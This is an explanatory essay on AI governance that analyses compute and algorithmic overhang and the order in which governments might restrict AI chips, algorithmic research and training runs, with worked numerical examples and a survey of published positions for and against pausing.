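# Why the order in which AI chips, algorithms and training runs are restricted matters

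## The three inputs to AI progress and the meaning of overhang

AI progress depends on computer chips, algorithms, and the training runs in which developers combine the two to produce a model. Governments that wanted to slow or stop that progress could restrict any of the three, and people who have thought about this disagree over which to restrict first. Much of the disagreement concerns the inputs left unrestricted. If a government limits only training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, and developers may be able to use both as soon as the limit ends. This stored potential is usually called overhang.

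An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), and call the computing power that performs it "compute". The algorithms are the network's design, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and the methods engineers use to choose and prepare the data. Once training ends, developers run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost because a developer can copy a finished AI model any number of times. It treats inference as a cost that recurs with every use.

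### Effective compute

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the measure of this, and researchers often fold it together with raw compute into one quantity:

effective compute = C × A

Here C is the training compute in FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. If A has risen to 4, one operation now achieves as much as four did in the base year.

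Suppose a developer's largest run in the base year takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years later, the developer owns enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and its methods have improved 3.5-fold a year, so A is 3.5², or about 12. A full-sized run now amounts to 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, about 120 times the base-year figure, with a factor of 10 from extra chips and about 12 from better methods. If the developer had bought no more chips, better methods alone would have raised its effective compute to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

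The tenfold growth in chips is an assumption for the example. The factor of 3.5 comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which derives it partly from how the length of tasks a model can complete rises with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Other estimates are lower. In the studies *GATE* relies on, the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. That is a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year, which would make A roughly 3 to 6 after two years instead of 12.

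Effective compute is a rough accounting measure. *GATE* lists among its limitations that a single number for algorithmic progress doesn't capture how an improvement can be worth more at one scale of computation than at another. Some methods help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones. For those methods, A depends on C, so a value of A measured in small runs will understate what chips and methods yield together in large runs.

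### Stock, flow and the uses of a chip

The compute stock is all the AI chips usable at a given time, and the flow is what factories add to it in a year. The flow of AI chips has been very large relative to the stock. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, installed AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that pace, capacity grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and chips less than a year old provide roughly 70% of it. In its first year, a halt to production would prevent an addition more than twice the size of everything now installed, but the chips already installed would keep working.

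Chip-makers cannot quickly raise the flow of new chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to an existing chip factory, or fab, takes about two years, and the very largest data centres can take longer. A better chip design adds to the output of the installed stock only as new chips arrive, whereas a better algorithm raises the output of every chip already in place. *GATE* includes this difference in its equations. The companies that train the leading models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

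Each of those companies uses some of its chips to serve customers. The rest make up its R&D compute, which it uses to run experiments, generate training data, and carry out the final training run that produces the model it releases. Experiment compute is the part used to find and test new methods.

People who write about restrictions often repeat that final training runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute. The figure comes from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Press reports of investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was an accounting charge that spread the actual expense over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion for all R&D compute. It separately estimated that the final runs of OpenAI's released models cost roughly $500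 million in total. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days.

Several of those steps are guesses. The guess about accounting has a modest effect, since the share would be 12% if the charge covered one year and 8% if it covered three. The investor documents also dated from September 2024, so they included a projection for the last quarter.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used filings that two Chinese developers made before listing their shares in Hong Kong. They found that final training runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Chips sit idle between jobs more often during experiments than during a final run,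 so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending. OpenAI's split may also have changed since the estimate was made, because the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, around seven times its 2024 total. Still, even MiniMax's share leaves more than three quarters of R&D compute spending outside the final run.

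### What each restriction would forbid

A hardware halt would ban companies from producing or installing new AI chips. A research restriction would ban people from developing, publishing or using better AI algorithms. A training cap would ban any single training run above a set level of compute or capability.

In the formula, a hardware halt fixes the stock from which developers draw C, a research restriction holds down A, and a training cap limits either C or the product of C and A, depending on how the rule defines its limit. Real proposals can fit more than one of these categories. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from 2026, would cap each company's total R&D compute and keep a cap on single training runs only as a backstop. The reason is that if most of the compute goes into experiments, a rule about final runs barely affects the search for better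 methods. A cap on total R&D compute slows that search without forbidding any particular idea.

### What counts as an overhang

An overhang is the capability gain that developers could quickly obtain from existing but unused inputs. This definition follows *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts. The post describes how far leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities "if they wanted to and were allowed to", and suggests measuring this gain in orders of magnitude of training compute. The definition excludes chips still on order and money that could buy chips not yet made.

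The earlier example shows how much the size of an overhang depends on the rule. Each row below describes the developer's position after two years.

| Rule in force | Largest run, C (FLOP) | Efficiency in use, A | Effective compute (FLOP) | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 12 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | None |
| Training cap at 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 12 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 10-fold, from chips |
| Training cap at base-year capability | 8 × 10²⁴ | 12 | 10²⁶ | 120-fold, from chips and methods |
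| Research restriction, no new methods found | 10²⁷ | 1 | 10²⁷ | None |
| Research restriction, new methods found but banned | 10²⁷ | 1 | 10²⁷ | 12-fold, from methods |
| Hardware halt | 10²⁶ | 12 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | None |

The table is an idealisation. Under a hardware halt, for example, a developer could still give one run a larger share of its existing chips. Still, the table shows that a hardware halt and a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP leave this developer with the same model but different amounts in reserve, and the case for restricting hardware first starts from that difference. It also shows that the wording of a training cap matters. If the cap limits capability, gains from better methods build up in reserve along with those from chips, and the run needed to reach the limit shrinks twelvefold in two years, so many more organisations could afford it.

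A compute overhang, called a hardware overhang in older texts, is the part of an overhang that comes from unused chips. An algorithmic overhang is the part that comes from known but unused methods.

People also use "overhang" for the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the much smaller amount needed to run it. A reader's comment under the AI Impacts post roughly estimates that GPT-4 took perhaps 10,000 chips to train and takes about 8 to run. On those numbers, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. The gap widens as models grow. A model three times as large takes three times as much compute to run but about nine times as much to train, because developers also give it more data. The gap exists with or without restrictions, but under a restriction it means that anyone who obtains a finished model, by theft or otherwise, needs only a small number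 of chips to use it.

Extra compute spent running a model can also substitute for training compute. A developer can have the model reason for longer, or try many answers and keep the best. *GATE* adopts the estimate that every one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, up to a few orders in total. A developer whose training runs are capped at 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore spend a hundred times more compute on each answer and, on suitable tasks, match a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP.

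### From a missing algorithm to a rule

The idea is older than any proposal to cap training. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common argument that cheap hardware with the processing power of a human brain would bring human-level AI within a couple of decades, and considered what would happen if software turned out to be the hard part. Sandberg (2010) summarised the answer in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post written the day after the two presented the paper. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little left over for further copies, and growth from there can go no faster than the supply of chips. But if researchers are still looking for a missing software insight when chips become good enough, chips will go on getting cheaper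 for years in the meantime. Whoever finds the insight can then run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away, so AI that arrived late would also arrive suddenly. Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, as a possible precaution, but questions who would want to do so.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the same situation a "computing overhang" and wrote that AIs able to copy themselves across the available hardware might soon outnumber people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the idea in arguing that the step from human-level to far superhuman AI could be fast, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. AI Impacts' reference entry *Hardware overhang* (2018) keeps this sense, describing hardware that its owners can divert to powerful AI systems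 as soon as the software exists.

A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book raised a good objection to this version in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, the notes on that chapter. Hardware can partly make up for poor software, so if chips are cheap and useful, developers will already be using a great many of them before they reach human-level AI, and few will be idle when they do.

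Events after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 partly support this. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were then making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the industry could switch quickly to chips for language models. This was roughly the kind of overhang Shulman and Sandberg had in mind, and it did contribute to very fast growth. But much of it was factory capacity, which takes time to become working data centres, and developers used it up over several years.

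The word "overhang" took on its present use once people began to propose limits on training, such as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in 2023. AI Impacts considered a policy that restricts training compute, and asked whether rapid progress would follow when the policy ended. The reading group's objection does not apply in this case, because the policy forbids developers from putting chips to their most powerful use, even if they want to. Shulman and Sandberg worried about many copies of one new system, while the later writers worry mostly about a sudden jump in the size of training runs. A government can also raise a cap gradually, if it keeps control of the timing, while nobody can schedule a discovery. Whether developers would catch up to the earlier trend after a cap is a separate and disputed question.

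Some texts from 2026 use the term "dry tinder" instead. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies it to Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, software progress would pause while chip production continued. The tinder includes the growing stock of chips and the techniques that researchers would discover and publish but nobody would be allowed to use.

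### Three test cases

If training runs are capped at 10²⁶ FLOP, the overhang of a laboratory with spare chips depends on how quickly it could complete a larger run once the cap ended. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and Denain and Wu assume that training achieves at most about 35% of that. With 100,000 such chips, a laboratory needs 33 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and eleven months for one of 10²⁷. With a million chips, it could finish the larger run in 33 days. Both laboratories would train the same models under the cap, but only the one with a million chips could complete a run ten times larger within weeks of the cap's end.

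In the meantime, the company would rent out its spare chips, use them to serve customers, or run experiments that stay under the cap. "Unused" therefore means unused for the purpose that the rule forbids. The overhang is real to the extent that the company can call the chips back, and long contracts with customers would make that slower and more expensive.

A chip shortage looks like the opposite case, and the industry went through one in the spring of 2026. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several leading laboratories said they feared they had bought too little compute. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that the rental price of an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November, and that the three big makers of memory chips had already sold most of their supply for the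 year. When every chip is in use and no rule restricts training, there is no compute overhang, even if developers want to train larger models, because the gain they want depends on chips that do not yet exist.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests that less overhang would build up if a government capped training during such a shortage, because other demand would absorb the chips. That seems right, but the chips would still exist, and the shortage would raise the price of using the overhang more than it would reduce the number of chips. When the cap ended, a developer that expected a large enough advantage from a bigger run could outbid its own customers for the chips.

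The last case is a published method that nobody has scaled up. Suppose a university group reports a training technique that halves the compute needed in small experiments, and no large developer has adopted it. The method exists and is unused, but nobody knows whether the gain would vanish or grow in a large run. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives the example of reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. It says that reasoning would not have worked in any meaningful way at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however much compute researchers had spent looking for it. So the technique counts as algorithmic overhang only to the extent that it would work at scale, and testing that requires chips and permission to use them.

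In an open market, a method that developers leave unused is also suspect. Large developers read the same papers as everyone else, and one that ignores an easy doubling of efficiency has probably tried it privately or has reason to doubt it. That inference fails under a ban, because developers would leave forbidden methods unused even if they worked. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms and a joint body would decide which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country that broke the agreement could adopt the forbidden ones almost at once. The joint body would tend to ban the methods with the largest gains, so a stock of banned methods would probably be worth a good deal more than an equal number of those that developers neglect today.

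## The argument for restricting hardware first

If chips and methods pile up behind a training cap, a government might do better to stop the chips first. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a government restricts a late step in AI development, such as training, the inputs to that step keep accumulating.
2. Restrictions can end suddenly, because a government repeals them or because somebody breaks them.
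3. When a restriction ends, capability jumps, and the jump grows with the chips and methods that have accumulated.
4. A large jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years.
5. Stopping chips first, then algorithmic research, then training runs leaves less to accumulate. A government that cannot impose all three restrictions at once should therefore impose them in that order.

### Who holds which part

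Many more people accept the premises of this argument than its conclusion. Belrose (2023), who opposes pausing AI, stated the premises most fully in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose pointed out that most proposals for a pause leave hardware out, because graphics chips have so many other uses that a ban on improving them would be much harder to pass. Between 2006 and 2021, these chips' computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, hardware would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times after twenty years, and developers could use all of it for training as soon as the pause ended.

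Those figures measure only how much better chips get for the same money. They leave out growth in the number of chips, which has lately been much faster. Installed capacity is doubling every seven months, and at that rate it grows 16-fold in two years and four months.

Belrose relies heavily on the fourth premise and thinks sudden jumps account for almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Engineers make a model safe by watching how it behaves, correcting it and checking the result. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, they can also use the older, well-tested model to help check the new one. After a jump, they have less time for corrections and no trusted model of nearly the same strength.

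*Pause For Thought* (Alexander 2023) summarises an online debate about pausing AI among people who all thought the technology dangerous. None of them defended the simple six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for. One reason was that six months without large training runs would slow algorithmic research only slightly and chip development not at all, so progress would come in a single jump after the pause instead of gradually. Alexander also wrote that if chips and methods keep improving for decades, people will eventually be able to train a powerful model on a laptop, which no government could police. Restrictions on training therefore become harder to enforce as better chips and methods make training cheaper.

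Advocates of hardware restrictions often cite a contrast that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* in October 2023. He wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce risk significantly if it included a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West, with no pause on new hardware, would have "more ambiguous impacts". It could lead to "faster catch-up growth in a later period with more hardware" and drive development to countries with laxer rules. The passage supports including hardware in a pause, but it doesn't discuss which restriction should come first. The two pauses also differ in how much of the world they cover, so hardware explains only part of the difference Christiano saw.

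Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted all three restrictions at once. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) feared that a temporary ban on large training runs, without restrictions on chips or algorithms, could end in "extraordinarily fast progress". He still thought such a ban would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support and meant it to last until scientists could put a limit on the risks. He thought a similar ban would be bad if it were enforced only patchily and imposed by executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn. He had little confidence in either judgment, but the two cases differ mostly on premise 2, how likely the ban is to collapse.

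In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, the campaign group PauseAI quotes Belrose's warning about overhang and calls it "a serious concern", though it adds that there are strong arguments against an overhang occurring at all. To address the concern, the group supports pausing improvements to chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. It expects the rules on chips to be easier to enforce.

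Two essays single out hardware. Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, proposes halting the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, would also close the factories and remove chips already in use. Neither relies mainly on overhang, so both arguments would hold even if the overhang turned out to be small. Knaan Harpaz worries that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, reach the level of the leading companies within months, and sees limiting chips as the only way to stop them. Krueger wants to avoid a future in which dangerous AI becomes cheap to build and governments resort to mass surveillance to prevent it.

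### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute stock doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Both start at 1, as does the frontier, which is the effective compute of the strongest model trained so far. A government introduces one restriction at the start of each year and lifts all three after year three. Its training cap limits capability, so the frontier stays where it was when the cap began.

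| Order | End of year | Restriction added that year | Compute stock | Efficiency | Frontier | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-first | 1 | Chips | 1 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Hardware-first | 2 | Research | 1 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Hardware-first | 3 | Training | 1 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Training-first | 1 | Training | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6-fold |
| Training-first | 2 | Research | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12-fold |
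| Training-first | 3 | Chips | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12-fold |

In the hardware-first order, the compute stock stays at 1. Researchers triple efficiency in year one, and developers use the better methods straight away, so the frontier rises to 3. The research restriction keeps the frontier at 3 in year two. When the training cap takes effect in year three, developers have no unused capacity for it to hold back.

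In the training-first order, the cap holds the frontier at 1 from the start. During year one, chips double and efficiency triples, which creates a 6-fold overhang. The research restriction stops efficiency gains in year two, but chips double again and the overhang reaches 12-fold. The hardware halt keeps it there in year three. When the restrictions end, developers can go from 1 to 12 as soon as they can complete a large enough run. Without restrictions, effective compute would grow 6-fold a year, so this jump equals nearly seventeen months of ordinary progress.

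Restricting training first does have the advantage of holding the frontier at 1 for all three years, while restricting hardware first lets it triple in the first year. Karnofsky thought it hard to rule out that even a modest step beyond the best models of 2023 would be catastrophic. Anyone who believes this of today's models could reasonably cap training now and accept the risk of a jump later. A government able to impose all three restrictions on the first day would not have to choose, since the frontier would stay at 1 and nothing would accumulate.

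If the cap limited FLOP instead of capability, the frontier would rise to 3, and only the 4-fold growth in chips would be left to release.

The example supports restricting training last, but it gives no reason to restrict chips before research. If the government stopped research in year one, chips in year two and training in year three, the frontier would end at 2, again with nothing unused. This is lower than the hardware-first result of 3 because methods improve faster than the chip stock grows in this example.

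One doubtful assumption in the example is that research would continue at full speed without new chips. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a hardware halt could slow them down. If it cut the first year's gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 1.7-fold, stopping hardware first would leave the frontier at 1.7, below the 2 that comes from stopping research first. Stopping research first leaves the frontier lower than stopping hardware first if researchers can more than double efficiency in a year on a fixed stock of chips, and higher if they achieve less than a doubling.

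The example also assumes that chip-makers keep expanding when nobody may train a larger model. Weaker demand could make the overhang much smaller. If the cap reduced demand and the stock of chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, the training-first overhang would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 3, or about 7-fold. If the stock stopped growing, a 3-fold overhang from better methods would remain unless research stopped too.

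### Why chips would come before algorithms

The usual reason for restricting chips before algorithms is that governments can find and count chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest account of this in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing for stopping the development of AI that surpasses humans. They note that only a few firms can make AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. One of the key machines, which prints the circuit pattern with extreme ultraviolet light, is made only by the Dutch company ASML. It weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* treats the same supply chain as the practical means of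 preventing a dangerous training run.

Advocates of chip controls disagree about whether governments could also find data centres. Knaan Harpaz writes that it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab". Yudkowsky and Soares think states could find the large ones, which draw as much power as a small city, give off heat that satellites can detect and usually depend on overhead power lines. If they are right, governments could also enforce a training cap, at least while a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. Ease of enforcement would then be a weaker reason to start with factories. But if even large data centres can be hidden, production may be the only stage that governments can control.

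Algorithms are much harder to police than chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, observes that the United States might be able to confirm that China is building no new data centres, but would struggle to rule out a secret research programme running on chips that had escaped monitoring. Carlsmith adds that surveillance thorough enough to rule this out would itself be frightening, more so than the monitoring that chips require.

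Research restrictions might still accomplish a lot. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, only hundreds or low thousands of people may have the skills to improve leading algorithms. Most of them would obey a law, and a government could require a licence to publish certain work, as it does for some exports. But those figures come from counting staff at the top companies, and tens of millions of people work as software engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that control will become harder once AI systems can do parts of the research, because people can easily copy those systems.

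A hardware halt also slows research somewhat, because experiments need chips, and nobody has to inspect ideas to enforce it. Restricting research has no comparable effect on chip production. If chips keep accumulating while research is paused, the stockpile may also be more dangerous later. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a simple model posted on an online forum, concludes that if advanced AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency could greatly increase the maximum speed of later progress, partly because developers could run more copies of an AI researcher from the start.

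Delaying restrictions on hardware also does more harm than delaying restrictions on algorithms. Krueger points out that dismantling the supply chain becomes less effective each year, because the number of advanced chips in use grows and knowledge of how to make them spreads. At the recent rate of growth, waiting a year to halt production would more than triple the stock left in place. Publishing a better algorithm can't be undone either, but the algorithm is of little use to anyone who can't get enough chips to run it.

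### Lifting restrictions gradually

A government could try to avoid the jump by raising a training cap in steps. AI Impacts recommends a ceiling that rises gradually rather than one that disappears on a fixed date. Christiano suggested limiting how fast effective training compute may grow, so that society can adjust more smoothly. If governments could be relied on to raise the cap gradually, premise 2 would fail, and the order in which they imposed restrictions would matter much less.

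Belrose points out that even a careful phase-out of a pause makes hardware available for training faster than it would have been without a pause. In the training-first example, the government has a 12-fold overhang to release after year three. If it lets chip production and research resume and raises the cap 6-fold a year, the old pace of progress, chips and methods together will also grow 6-fold a year, so the overhang will stay at 12-fold. To use it up within three years, the government would have to raise the cap almost 14-fold a year.

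The government could instead keep the restrictions on chips and research while it raised the training cap. The frontier could then grow at the old pace, and developers would use up the overhang in about seventeen months. The argument therefore implies that the training cap should be lifted first, then the research restriction, and the hardware halt last. The same order applies to a government that restricted hardware first. It would have no overhang when the three years end, but it would create a twofold one if it let chip production resume a year before it lifted the cap.

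A government may also be unable to choose when its restriction ends. AI Impacts mentions that courts could strike the policy down, legislators could let it expire, or a government could drop it after a rival's sudden success. Belrose expects countries outside a pause to catch up, which would put pressure on participating countries to lift it quickly. PauseAI says it would keep a pause in place until developers know how to build AI safely. That avoids an arbitrary end date, but it doesn't prevent a later government from abandoning the policy. In Alexander's summary, the debate participant Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to keep it going. A commenter under Belrose's essay who defended international limits agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing every limit would make a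 sudden jump more likely.

A hardware halt is less exposed to this problem. When a government repeals a training cap, developers can use the whole stock of chips within weeks. When it repeals a halt on production, they have to wait for factories to make new chips, and a major factory upgrade takes about two years. Knaan Harpaz argues that governments could also release new chips in stages, through the same supply-chain controls they had used to stop them. The halt has to cover production, though. If it banned only the installation of chips, manufacturers could stockpile them, and repeal would release an overhang much like the one that builds up under a training cap.

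Some potential could also build up under a well-designed halt. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find a method that helps only in larger training runs, but the gain would arrive no faster than the new chips needed for those runs.

Carlsmith proposes a different remedy, in which regulators set safety standards for each new level of capability and let developers proceed once they meet them. Developers would use accumulated chips and methods at each approved step, so less would build up than during one long pause. The overhang at a step could still be large if approval took several years.

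### Altman's opposite conclusion

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same idea to argue for building advanced AI sooner. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and argues that a gradual transition to it would be safer than a sudden one. In a passage quoted in a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, Altman wrote that AGI should arrive soon and then take off slowly, meaning that the rise from the first AGI to far more powerful successors should be slow. He expected an early arrival to make a slow takeoff more likely, partly "due to less of a compute overhang". As in Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 case, the later AGI arrives, the more spare chips its makers will have for running extra copies.

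In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to build the strongest version of this argument, though neither fully accepted it. They concede that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better, if it could be arranged. But they argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, because there is little spare compute and the few leading companies, all Western in 2023, could coordinate more easily than a larger, more varied group. They also argue that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers would have powerful systems to study and governments would have a clearer idea of what to regulate. A leading company might therefore do well to use up the available overhang, even if that brings AGI closer.

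The compute overhang argument for building AI sooner assumes that the compute stock will grow whatever AI developers and governments do. Hadshar and Lintz say people are especially likely to disagree about whether anyone can slow AI without adding to the overhang. If governments can halt the growth of the chip stock, delaying AI would not add to the overhang, and this part of the case for hurrying disappears. Premises 1, 3 and 4 can therefore support either building AI sooner or halting chips, depending on whether governments can control chip production.

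In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also favours moving quickly at first, but for different reasons. The analysis considers only the interests of people alive today, some of whom would die while waiting for the benefits of advanced AI. Under many assumptions, the best course for them is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

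In another part of their supplement, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Altman that capability could rise abruptly even if developers had no spare chips. They say an AI that took a large fraction of the world's computing power to run might be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. These could soon lead to a thousand AIs that are smarter than humans and think thousands of times faster. They think there is much room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much power as a large light bulb. They add that if training takes the most compute, the end of a training run frees that hardware to run many copies of the new model.

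Restricting chips first would leave less hardware for a newly trained model to run on, but it could not guarantee a gradual rise in AI capabilities if better algorithms made each chip far more productive. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt chip production anyway, because they think nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI safe, however gradually it arrives. They also reject the idea that building AI sooner would help, because they think developers don't know how to make an AI that reliably cares about what its designers want, and wouldn't learn how by building more AIs as early as possible.

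They also point out that Altman himself went on to build far more computing hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy* (2024) made the same criticism when Altman was seeking money for chip manufacturing, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. In Altman's partial defence, new chips that developers use as soon as they arrive create no overhang while progress is unrestricted. But they increase the number of copies that the first AGI could run, which is the danger that building AGI early was supposed to reduce, and they add to the stock of chips that would already exist if training were later capped.

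## What happens when only training runs are restricted

The staged example assumed that developers can use all the chips and methods that accumulate under a training cap as soon as the cap ends. Many defenders of a pause doubt this. They expect a pause to slow the growth of chips and methods too, and they think developers would need a long time to catch up. People also disagree about whether rapid catch-up would be more dangerous than the same progress without a pause.

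### Returning to the old curve or resuming at the old rate

Two simple models give the upper and lower extremes for how long a pause in training runs delays AI progress. In the first, chips and algorithms improve as fast as they would have without the pause, and capabilities catch up to their original trend once it ends, so a capability expected well after the pause still arrives on its original date. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays every later capability by a year.

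Suppose a cap freezes the developer's models for the first of the two years in which its effective compute would have grown 120-fold, or about 11-fold a year. If the developer returns to its old curve when the cap ends, its first full-sized run uses 11 times the effective compute of its last one before the cap, and by the end of the second year it reaches 120 times its starting level, as it would have without the cap. If it instead resumes growing at its old rate, there is no jump, and it reaches only 11 times its starting level by the end of the second year.

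The choice of model also determines how much a voluntary pause sets back a leading company. If capability catches up to its old trend after the pause, the company recovers its lead. If progress only resumes at its old rate, a six-month pause shortens the lead by six months.

Neither model is realistic. Developers would use the chips and papers that appeared during a pause. But a team learns from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP will go better if the team completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Each new model also brings in revenue and helps write the code for its successor, and a paused company would miss out on both. Some methods can only be tested in a run as large as the leading ones. So capability would probably stay below the old curve for some time after a pause, though nobody knows how far below or for how long.

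### Whether chips and methods would keep growing

The strongest reason to expect incomplete catch-up is that a pause reduces demand for everything that goes into AI. If companies may not train larger models, they have less reason to order chips. Chip-makers then have less reason to build factories and design better products, investors put less money into research, and fewer people enter the field. Many of these steps also have to happen in sequence. A manufacturer that postpones a factory for three years can't build it in a month when the pause ends. Some defenders of a pause cite the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence, arguing that if manufacturers expanded cautiously even during a boom, they would be more cautious if their largest customers cut their orders.

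Critics reply that companies would still want chips to run the models they already have. They also blame the chip shortage on physical limits to how fast anyone can build, and on a dominant supplier with little reason to produce more. They think a cap on the largest training runs would barely affect either cause.

Published figures on how companies use their chips support the critics, at least on the immediate effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might report its compute use, with 64% going to research and development that makes models more capable. Final training runs account for between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending, and the companies training the leading models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If the example is typical, banning every final run would directly remove at most about 3 to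 8% of world demand for AI compute.

The indirect effect could be much larger. Investors pay for data centres years in advance because they expect better models to bring in more revenue, and a cap would weaken that expectation if they thought it would last. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that chips and methods would improve at their usual pace during a six-month pause, so the overhang would be worth a full six months of progress. Under a five-year restriction, weaker demand would slow hardware progress, because chip-makers improve largely through practice and high-volume production, and the overhang would grow more slowly each year. The essay treats the size of this effect as uncertain, since it depends on how chip-makers and cloud companies respond to falling orders.

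During a three-year cap on capability, the stock of installed chips would grow about 35-fold if it kept doubling every seven months. Methods would improve 5-fold to 43-fold over the same period, depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Together they would create an overhang of roughly 170-fold to 1,500-fold. If weak demand held the growth of the stock to 1.5-fold a year, the overhang would be about ten times smaller but still roughly 17-fold to 145-fold, and most of it would come from methods.

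Even a large overhang doesn't shorten the time spent at the dangerous levels if developers take as long to use it up as they would have taken to make the same progress without a pause. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would take two years without a pause, the overhang shortens it substantially only if developers can use it up in much less than two years. That is plausible for the first step, because a company with idle or rented chips could complete a larger run within a few months. It is less plausible for a thousandfold gain, which would probably take several generations of models.

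A pause also delays dangerous AI for as long as it lasts if somebody would otherwise have built it during that time, even if progress catches up later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an overhang makes a restriction harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more damage than the delay prevents. They add that the faster progress may never come, because governments or companies could keep the limit in place or lift it gradually.

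### Critical windows

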